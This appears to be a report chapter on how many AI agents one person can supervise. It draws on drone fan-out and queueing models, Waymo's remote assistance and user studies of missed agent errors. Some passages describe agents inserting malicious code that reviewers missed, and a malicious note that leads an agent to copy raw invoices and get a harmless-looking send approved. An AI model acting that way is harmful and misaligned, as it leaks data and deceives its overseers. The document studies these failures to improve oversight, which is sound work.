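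A perfect agent wouldn't need checking, but its supervisor doesn't know that it is perfect, and she learns how reliable it is largely by checking its work. The time this takes limits how many agents she can supervise. How long she should keep checking everything depends on what an error costs. At $40 an hour, a three-minute check costs $2. If one unit of work in a hundred contains a silent failure and she catches 80% of these failures, she needs 125 checks on average, or $250, to catch one. Checking everything is worth it if the average error would cost more than $250.

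The formula also assumes that each worker handles one unit an hour. A supervisor who can supervise 14 of these workers can supervise only two agents that work seven times as fast, and not quite three even if the agents never need help.

### A cost model for replacing people

Banerjee and Singh ask when a firm would replace a person with an agent. Their Human-AI Substitution Principle gives the condition as

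C′ + λR′ < C + λR

C is the person's cost and R is the risk of using that person. The marked letters are the same quantities for the agent, and λ is the weight the firm gives to risk. The firm may therefore choose a person over an agent that is cheaper to run if the agent's errors, legal exposure or effect on the firm's reputation are bad enough.

The worked example is a professional services firm with 341 staff, made up of 256 analysts and four layers of managers, in which each manager has four direct subordinates. An analyst costs about $101,500 a year including the risk term, while an agent costs about $41,000, of which $30,000 is the risk term. In the model, the firm therefore replaces the analysts with agents.

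The agent's $41,000 doesn't include pay for anyone who checks its work. Banerjee and Singh place monitoring and human oversight in a multiplier for coordination costs, but that multiplier has no effect at the bottom level, where the analysts are. By their figures, a junior manager costs about $139,100, so if each one supervises four agents, supervision adds about $35,000 per agent. The agent in this example then costs about $76,000, which is still less than the analyst, who also needs supervision. The analyst would be cheaper only if a manager could supervise no more than two agents and the cost of supervising the analyst were ignored.

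The model's prediction about spans is much less well supported. Banerjee and Singh conclude that the firm will drop a layer of managers and that the average span will widen from four to about six to eight. But the wider span follows arithmetically from dropping the layer, since three layers can cover 256 workers only if the average span is about 6.3. They assume that the firm can drop the layer without raising its costs, and their calculation doesn't account for whether a manager with six or eight subordinates would still notice mistakes.

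In the example, middle managers are the most likely to be replaced, and they would otherwise do much of the checking. This result depends on the scores Banerjee and Singh chose for how feasible replacement is at each level. Based on cost alone, the incentive to replace someone is greatest at the very top.

### When to take back control

A supervisor doesn't have to watch every project all the time. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a single project that switches between two ways of working. In one, a person directs the work with help from AI and decides how much to check. In the other, an agent works alone with a small automatic safeguard.

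They assume that errors come in bursts. The rate of errors at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is a background rate, and each past error, at time tᵢ, adds an amount φ that fades as the error ages. (This λ is unrelated to Banerjee and Singh's weight on risk.) Checking weakens the effect of past errors on future ones. The supervisor weighs the quality of the project against the costs of running it, checking it, handing it over and tolerating unstable results.

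There is some evidence that agents' errors come in bursts. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, and later reported that a setup step was missing although it had inspected code containing that step. Yan and colleagues labelled errors in 163 such sessions and tested their predictions on 78 of them, which contained 52 errors. A model that took earlier errors into account predicted later ones better than one that did not. Yan and colleagues chose the sessions and labelled the errors themselves, and they call the analysis exploratory.

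In a simulation of supervision, a computer learned by trial and error when to hand over control. It did better than either leaving the agent alone or keeping a person in charge throughout. It was more likely to call for human control after a burst of errors, and more likely to hand the work back after a quiet period.

When the fixed cost of human operation rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline, the share of time under human control fell from 76.0% to 13.7% for projects that began under the agent. If one person moved between many such projects, they could handle about 1.3 projects at the lower cost and about seven at the higher cost. Both figures are too high in practice because they assume that no two projects ever need the person at once. Experiments on fan-out, the number of machines one operator can keep working, deal with the same problem.

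The person's span would grow fivefold here, with no improvement in the agent, because supervision became too expensive to use as often. With errors as likely to cluster as in the baseline, they became more frequent and the final quality of the project fell. A firm with seven projects per person may therefore have reliable agents or may have decided to accept more failures.

Yan and colleagues also assume that the supervisor sees every relevant error as soon as it happens. If failures were silent, she would see a quiet period and hand back control when she should keep it. They acknowledge that delays in detection can let errors accumulate and may make sustained supervision more valuable, but leave this for later work.

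### The argument from requisite variety

Some writers think that one person can't supervise a large group of agents even in principle. They appeal to the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated in the 1950s. It says that a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if it has enough different responses to the disturbances the system faces. Suppose agents can fail in twelve ways and a supervisor can only approve, reject or restart. If any given response leads to a different result for each kind of failure, she can at best reduce twelve possible results to four. To get the same acceptable result every time, she would need twelve responses.

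Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the law to firms. The variety of agents' behaviour multiplies as firms add agents, tools and autonomy, while a person's capacity stays fixed. They conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", and state the requirement as

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

H is entropy, a measure of variety. H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the variety of the oversight, and H(A | O) is the variety left in the agents' behaviour once the oversight is known.

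This inequality can't show that oversight fails, because it is always true. The right-hand side is the information that the agents' behaviour and the oversight share, which can never exceed the variety of the oversight. Even a supervisor who approves everything satisfies it, because both sides are then zero. Ashby's law is about the variety that remains in the results, which the inequality leaves out.

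Telukunta and colleagues also give a second condition, which is more useful:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the gain from tools such as summaries, automatic sorting of cases and rules that pass only exceptions to a person. The firm can also reduce V(agents) by restricting what the agents may do. So the argument doesn't rule out one person supervising many agents, if the tools help enough or the restrictions are tight enough.

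This condition is hard to test because it is unclear what a firm should count. An agent can word an email in a million ways, but the supervisor may only need to know whether it promises a refund. One response can also deal with many kinds of failure. A $500 limit on payments, for example, prevents every larger wrong payment, whatever caused it. Variety also has little to do with volume. A supervisor who faces a thousand copies of the same simple mistake has enough kinds of response but not enough time, so she also needs the checking-time formula.

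The argument is more convincing for agents that affect one another. Telukunta and colleagues point out that possible interactions can grow with the square of the number of agents, so a firm that makes agents easier to deploy may deploy more than it can oversee. Ten agents form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Most of these pairs may never matter, as with Graicunas's count of relationships, but a firm can reduce the number that might. If it divides twenty agents into five groups of four and prevents the groups from sharing memory or tools, only 30 pairs can interact directly.

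### Whether agents will make firms smaller

By Coase's theory, cheap agents could move work out of firms. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) say in slides for *The Coasean Singularity?* that many transaction costs are labour costs and that AI may lower them radically. A company that employs designers to avoid the trouble of finding and hiring freelancers might instead have an agent find freelancers and negotiate with them. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy.

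The same agents can make it cheaper to organise work inside a firm, by tracking progress and preparing reports. Under Coase's rule, the firm's choice depends on which cost is lower after these changes. Suppose arranging a job costs $100 through the market and $80 inside the firm, so the firm does the job itself. If agents reduce the market cost to $40 and the internal cost to $30, the firm still does the job itself. If they reduce the internal cost only to $50, the firm buys the work on the market instead.

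Making transactions easier can also create work for the other party. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, employers receive more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues discuss this kind of congestion and treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. A purchasing manager could have the same trouble if her agent collects 200 quotes and the sellers' agents send her 200 more.

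A firm can also employ fewer people while its output stays the same or grows. If each unit takes three minutes to check, the owner of a small business could supervise agents that do the work of 14 clerks. She would have no employees and the output of a much larger firm. To double that output, she would need a second person who can judge the work or a faster way to check it.

The effort needed to check work also affects whether a company does it or buys it from a supplier. A company that can test a finished program in an hour can buy it from a supplier whose agents it has never seen. If it can judge the program only by following how the agents built it, it has a reason to keep the agents and their supervisor in-house.

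## Experiments and working fleets with one operator and many vehicles

In the 1960s, engineers at MIT studied how a person on Earth could control a distant robot arm despite the delay in radio signals, which take about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return. Steering every movement was slow because the operator had to move the arm a little, wait, and look at the result. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell proposed giving the machine a short goal and letting it work out the movements itself, which they called supervisory control. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the results. People who supervise AI agents do much the same work.

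Armed forces later applied the idea to drones, which often needed several operators each. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes a growing effort to have one operator control several drones instead. The resulting experiments are the oldest direct evidence on how one person supervises many autonomous machines. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite simulations in which one person controlled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. The range is wide partly because some operators nearly flew the vehicles themselves, while others only changed the vehicles' plans.

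### Fan-out

Suppose a drone can fly for 20 minutes before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and an operator then needs 4 minutes to put it right. The 20 minutes are its neglect time and the 4 minutes its interaction time. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can attend to five others for 4 minutes each, then return to the first just as it needs help. The operator can therefore keep six drones working. This number is the fan-out:

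fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed the measure for ground robots in the early 2000s, and Jacob Crandall worked with them on the version that uses neglect time. The arithmetic is the same as in Garicano's span formula, with a robot in place of a worker.

Neglect time depends on what standard of flying counts as acceptable. If the operator's employer accepts a lower standard and lets each drone go 40 minutes without help, the fan-out rises to 11, although neither the drone nor the operator has improved.

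Six is also an idealized figure, since it requires the operator to work every minute, the drones to need help strictly in turn, and the operator always to know which one is next. Crandall and Cummings (2007) also assume that the robots do independent tasks, so helping one never creates work with another.

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula for the time a vehicle spends waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add this waiting time to the interaction time:

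fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The operator also needs time to remember what a drone was doing, and Cummings and Mitchell count that time as part of the interaction. If waiting and remembering together add 4 minutes to each visit, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5 (20 ÷ 8 + 1).

The correction is rough because the formula treats reorientation, which uses up the operator's time, the same as a drone's wait in a queue, which doesn't. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as an upper limit, not as a prediction of exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

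### Why waits grow so quickly

Vehicles don't need help at even intervals. Two may need it in the same minute, and then none for half an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, vary randomly in length and go to one person. The average wait before that person starts on a request is

ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × the average time per request

where ρ is the share of time the person is busy. At 70% busy, the average wait is 2.3 times the length of a request. At 90% it is 9 times, and at 95% it is 19 times. If requests take 4 minutes each, the waits are about 9, 36 and 76 minutes.

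The wait doubles when an operator goes from 90% to 95% busy because a backlog shrinks only when the operator has time to spare, and that time falls from six minutes an hour to three.

This model exaggerates the problem for a person with a handful of drones, because a waiting drone doesn't send new requests. The next table allows for this. It uses the same averages of 20 and 4 minutes and assumes that actual times vary randomly around them.

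| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Drones working acceptably, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.7 |
| 12 | almost 100% | 24 minutes | 5.0 |

With the ideal fan-out of six drones, an average of only four are working acceptably at any time. Doubling the fleet to twelve raises that average by about one, and no fleet size would raise it above five. The share of drones working acceptably falls gradually as the fleet grows, and a manager who counts only drones in the air wouldn't notice.

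Naval research takes a similar approach. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes supervision as a flow of tasks through a system, which lets designers track the operator's workload task by task. Under this model, two fleets of six drones can differ greatly in how hard they are to supervise.

### What happened in the experiments

In one of the best-known tests, published in 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight towards urgent targets while handling other tasks. The operators had 8, 12 or 16 highly autonomous missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness, meaning they understood less about what the missiles were doing and what would happen next.

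Cummings and Mitchell cite the study, along with other work, as evidence that operators do significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Under a 70% limit, the operator in the table should have four drones, or at most five, instead of six. But the study tested only three fleet sizes, so we can't tell from it whether performance drops suddenly at 70% or declines steadily.

Cummings and Mitchell studied the delays more closely. Twelve people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, but the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, also had to arm and fire the weapons. Everyone trained for at least 90 minutes, then completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and the other with thirteen.

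The participants used four versions of the display, with three people on each:

- a table of times and targets
- a coloured timeline with the same information
- a timeline that also marked busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them
- a timeline on which the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds

Cummings and Mitchell expected more automation to shorten the delays, and it partly did. But most of the waiting came from problems the operator hadn't noticed. A drone might circle over a target because its operator had forgotten to fire, or fly towards a known threat while the operator did nothing. On average, these lapses lasted 264 seconds, while a drone waited 35 seconds for its turn and 82 seconds for the operator to deal with a problem. The lapses made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

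When Cummings and Mitchell put the delays from the harder session into their formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The smallest fall was with the display that fired automatically, where operators mostly had to veto mistakes.

Operators using the display with suggestions performed worst. They kept adjusting the schedule to remove busy periods the computer had predicted, and lost track of what the drones were doing. Large queues formed late in the harder session, when several difficult changes of plan came at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators weren't effectively controlling even the four drones they had. Individual operators can therefore face sudden backlogs even when average performance declines gradually.

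The ranking of the displays is weak evidence because only three people used each one. Everyone in the experiment supervised four drones, so the reductions in capacity come from the formula, not from watching people fail with larger fleets. The finding about unnoticed problems is better supported, because the effect appeared in both sessions and was by far the largest source of delay.

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, modeled how changes to the team or the system would affect overall performance. Other writers still sought a single limit on the number of vehicles. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* gives a limit of 16 craft for simple control tasks, taken from air traffic control and drone studies, but adds that the maximum depends heavily on how complex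 the tasks are. In Cummings and Guerlain's study, participants were already performing poorly with 16 missiles.

Later swarm trials used many more vehicles. Julie Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University took part in a military field exercise in which one commander directed more than 100 ground and air robots, and they estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. The estimates often exceeded their threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander could still complete the missions. The commander ordered tactics for groups of robots and left the software to assign individual ones, so the swarm was closer to Groth's few orchestrators than to a hundred separate agents. Even a low workload wouldn't show that the commander would have noticed one robot doing the wrong thing.

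### Remote staff for driverless vehicles

Driverless-taxi companies now run fleets far larger than those in the early experiments. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the remote staff who help their vehicles. Waymo replied, and also reported in *Advice, not control* (2026), that about 70 such people are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person on duty.

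This figure resembles the number of agents deployed per person, because it includes vehicles that are charging or parked. Waymo declined to give the senator its official ratio of operators to vehicles.

Waymo's staff work as a pool rather than watching particular vehicles, so they don't supervise 43 each either. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a question, and the next free person with the right training answers it, usually in seconds. The car keeps control throughout and can reject the advice. Waymo writes that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers.

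Staff at other companies do similar jobs but have somewhat different powers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows its staff only to give information and advice (Aurora, 2026). Tesla's staff answer a queue of requests for help, but as a last resort they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

The high ratio is possible in large part because the staff are pooled. In the simple queue above, if one person is busy 90% of the time, a request waits on average nine times as long as it takes to handle. If ten equally busy people share one queue, the average wait falls to about two thirds of the handling time, because one of them is likely to become free soon. Pooling works only if a person can almost immediately understand a request from a car they have never dealt with.

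How busy the staff are depends on how often the cars need help. Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 34 for each hour that a staff member is on duty. If each trip led to one request that took 30 seconds to answer, staff would be busy 28% of the time. Three such requests per trip would keep them busy 85% of the time, well above the 70% threshold. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

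Staff can also give the wrong answer. The same investigation cites a case in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, says the car followed the worker's advice, although Waymo says its cars are designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions.

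Some companies manage workload directly. Zoox tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are. When they are too busy, it brings in more staff, moves work to another centre or makes fewer taxis available. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch, and removes tired staff from duty. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks.

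The ratios also depend on regulation. Human Progress (2026) reports that China long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three driverless vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and has since relaxed the rule.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to the company's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., these requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

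Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That count includes stops in ordinary traffic as well as those caused by dark traffic signals. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

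The system kept up for most of the afternoon, then became overloaded within about an hour. Pooling helps when cars need help at different times, but much less when one event makes hundreds of them send the same request to the pool at once.

Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the remote system treats every car as independent, an assumption the fan-out studies also made.

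Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Cummings, who led the missile and drone experiments and is now at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote assistance (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

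Waymo's remedies aim mainly to reduce the number of requests from its cars. An alert now warns the company when requests about dead signals rise suddenly. A staff member can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives each car there less reason to request help and can replace hundreds of separate answers with one decision.

### Rules for drone pilots

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2022), one person may not act as the pilot of more than one small drone at a time. An operator who wants to fly several at once needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to a Tempest Droneworx report on the FAA's website.

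In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* says the rules would replace the traditional pilot with an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would monitor individual flights. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* says one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet of highly automated drones in some circumstances, but only a single drone in others.

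The proposal would also limit a company with a basic permit to flying 100 drones at once for package delivery, or 25 for uses such as farming and surveying (DRONELIFE, 2025). The limits apply per company, so a firm with 100 delivery drones could comply whether two people or twenty were supervising them.

Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA had still not published the final rule by 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. The proposal includes other restrictions that make the drones easier to oversee. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the drones would fly no higher than 400 feet and take off from places chosen in advance, and the FAA would have to approve each area of operation.

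### What carries over to office work

Queueing theory applies to anyone who answers requests, including a manager with ten AI agents. If the agents need her at unpredictable times, she can't be busy every minute and still answer them promptly. The 70% threshold is a sensible starting point, but it comes from people controlling simulated vehicles under time pressure, so it probably won't be exactly the same for someone reading contracts.

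Fan-out is much harder to calculate for an office agent because nobody knows its neglect time. A drone's designer can define acceptable performance as staying on course and measure how long the drone does so. An agent that prepares a sales forecast may use the wrong currency in the third minute and continue for an hour with no sign of trouble. Its neglect time seems to be an hour because it ran that long without asking for help.

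The operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had a map, a timeline and a status display for every drone, and they still took more than four minutes on average to notice problems they had at first missed. A supervisor of AI agents in an office has no map that shows every agent's state, and coloured marks like Groth's don't reveal an error that the agent has missed. Suppose an agent works well for 20 minutes, then makes an error that nobody notices for two hours and that takes 4 minutes to fix. It works acceptably for 20 of every 144 minutes, or 14% of the time. Giving the supervisor fewer agents won't improve this unless she uses the extra time to look for errors.

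Waymo's ratio is therefore a poor guide to how many agents an office worker can supervise. Its remote staff answer questions from the cars, but they aren't expected to notice a car that drives badly and doesn't ask for help. Waymo can defend this arrangement because it has a long record of how its cars drive when nobody is watching. It told Senator Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. A firm could make a similar argument if it had a similar record of its agents' errors, but not if it knew only how rarely they ask for help.

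Stopping can also cause more trouble in an office than on the road. A taxi that can't get an answer can usually pull over, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. If an agent stops after paying half the suppliers on a list, someone has to find out which ones it paid.

Pooling helps vehicle fleets a great deal but may help offices less. A trained operator who is new to the situation can see from a camera image that a lane is blocked, but a colleague who picks up a question from an agent working on a merger may need half an hour to understand the deal. Pooling suits agents that handle large numbers of similar cases, such as refund requests, while specialised work needs a supervisor who already knows it. That supervisor still needs time to reorient herself whenever she switches between agents. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate this time from the rest of the interaction, even in a simulation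 that recorded every click.

Something like the blackout can also happen in an office. If a supplier changes the format of its invoices, every agent that reads them may ask for help on the same morning. One person could then answer the question for every agent at once, as with Waymo's area-wide marking. But if the agents don't recognise the change, they may all misread the invoices without asking, and there would be no surge of requests to trigger an alert.

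A drone that is waiting for help sends no new requests, so the queue can never be longer than the number of drones. The same limit applies to AI agents that wait for approval, but agents that keep working while their finished work awaits review can lengthen the queue indefinitely. If a reviewer can properly check 80 changes a day and her agents produce 90, she will have 200 unread changes after twenty working days. Unless the firm slows the agents down, as Zoox does with its taxis, she will either fall further behind or have to read less carefully.

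## Experiments on people checking AI agents

A supervisor can miss an error even with time to read all of the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people who knew some Python a coding agent and six small programming jobs. The agent's code was correct in two jobs. In another two, it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, with a comment that explained the problem. In the last two, it was wrong but passed the checks, so people would find the error only if they looked for it. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

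People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent failures with a recorded result. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the automatic checks, but often they only reran the example supplied or asked the agent to check its own code. One job was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would show this, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't. In 35 cases, people ran a check that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what the result meant.

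People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on jobs in which they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, though the longer figure includes time spent on the repair. When they recognised the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judges supervisors by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore give the careful ones the lowest ratings.

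### Attention when errors are rare

Research on older automation found that people watch a machine less closely once it has proved reliable. The same may be true of AI agents. In the Python study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent failures that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a single correct job came in between. Only six people were in the second group and the jobs differed, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

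Four of the six jobs in this study contained an error, as did at least a third of the cases in most of the other experiments on agents. Few firms would keep an agent that failed so often. Researchers need frequent errors because, at one error in a hundred, each participant would have to check about a hundred jobs to see one. But frequent errors also gave participants good reason to be suspicious. Supervisors who encounter an error once a week may well catch a smaller share of the errors.

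Other differences work in the opposite direction. One participant said the jobs felt low-stakes and that they would have checked serious work more. A supervisor at work may also know the code much better than a participant seeing it for the first time.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Failing to look for evidence is a different error, although it also ends with the supervisor approving a mistake. The five cases in which people exposed a defect and still missed it may be examples of automation bias.

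*ParallelPilot* cites a larger study in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted malicious code, and 94% failed to detect it. This was mostly due to a lack of checking, since minimal review accounted for two thirds of the failures. Even when a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts. Accepting the code despite a warning is closer to automation bias.

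A good explanation from the agent can make the bias worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and leaves a trace, a record of its steps in text and screenshots.

In the first study, twelve people each ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save on four visits to an aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the trace recorded that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the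 participant believed the trace.

The second study tested three ways of summarising the trace. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct:

- With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they caught 39% of the wrong answers.
- With a short text linked to screenshots, they caught 52%.
- With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they caught 65%, but took about nine minutes over each wrong answer.

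Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because it can show that the agent looked up a price without showing that it looked up the wrong one.

The third study tested a new display that combined the requirements and assumptions with links into the trace. Twelve new people judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the new display for four. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display, not a meaningful difference in a study this small.

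The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because people made fewer mistakes on correct answers, two of which they wrongly rejected when using the ordinary trace.

With the new display, people who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. People who missed one were more confident in their mistake, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Both estimates are very uncertain. But a firm that saw its reviewers become faster and more confident might well give them more agents, even if the reviewers caught no more errors, as happened in this study.

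Each judgement took just under four minutes. At that rate, a person who did nothing else could judge about 15 answers an hour, but would miss nearly half of the wrong ones.

### Losing track of the work

The missile operators in the earlier experiments lost situation awareness as the number of missiles grew, but people can also lose it while watching a single agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* using dark patterns, web designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data.

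In one experiment, 22 people each worked through 16 tasks on websites containing 16 kinds of dark pattern. Each person did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight. The researchers played recordings of Operator so that everyone saw the same agent behaviour. People could pause a recording, let it run to signal approval, or skip it to signal disagreement.

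Avoidance rose for ten of the patterns when people oversaw the agent and fell for two. For the other four, people always avoided the manipulation either way. These five were the hardest to avoid for people working alone:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
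| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Oversight seems to have helped mainly because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They often avoided the manipulation without recognising it. The choice of Operator may also explain some of the result, since it was the best of the six agents Tang and colleagues had tested.

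However, people reported seeing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. The difference is small and depends on self-reports, but the interviews suggest a cause. Several people had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent chose, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Eight people also described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and thirteen had to guess why it acted as it did.

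Following an agent's explanation is extra work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with reading code increased people's workload, regardless of their experience, and by about as much for short pieces of code as for long ones. People had to understand the code and also compare the AI's account with their own understanding. The study used an AI assistant rather than agents, but if the same holds for agents, splitting work into many small tasks won't make each one proportionately easier to check.

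ParallelPilot cites measurements showing that a coding agent produces text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. Three agents together would produce text at about twenty times that reading speed.

### Approval requests

An agent that asks for confirmation after every step wastes a person's time, but one that asks only at the end may have built many steps on an early mistake. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. The participants typically checked whether the result was right, then went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it, and had the agent redo the rest.

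Suppose a person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then

T(i, j) = C + P × T*(j) + Σ Pₘ × (Dₘ + Fₘ + Rₘ + T*(m − 1))

C is the time to confirm the result, and P is the chance that every step since the last check is right. Pₘ is the chance that the first error is at step m. In that case, the person spends Dₘ finding the error and Fₘ correcting it, and the agent spends Rₘ redoing the work. T* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given point. A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checkpoints that minimize the total expected time.

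Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The researchers assumed each step had an 87.5% to 93% chance of being right. Over 8 to 16 steps, this gives the agent about a one-in-three chance of finishing without an error.

Intermediate checks reduced the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when the error came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider.

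The model assumes that a person who looks at a wrong result will notice the error, and the experiment measured time and preference rather than missed errors. A person who missed 40% of errors at each checkpoint would let the agent continue after those errors, wrongly believing that the work so far was correct. The best checkpoint schedule for that person might be quite different.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured wrong approvals in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

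Eighty volunteers each decided on twelve requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers varied how much information the request contained, with 20 people seeing each version. Three of the versions were:

| Information shown | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
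| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |

People shown the usual short description approved more than half of the unsafe actions. Approval fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because they made only twelve decisions in about 20 minutes. They lacked the information to decide well. Supplying that information reduced mistakes but more than doubled the time per decision, which lowered the number of requests one person could handle from about 220 an hour to about 93.

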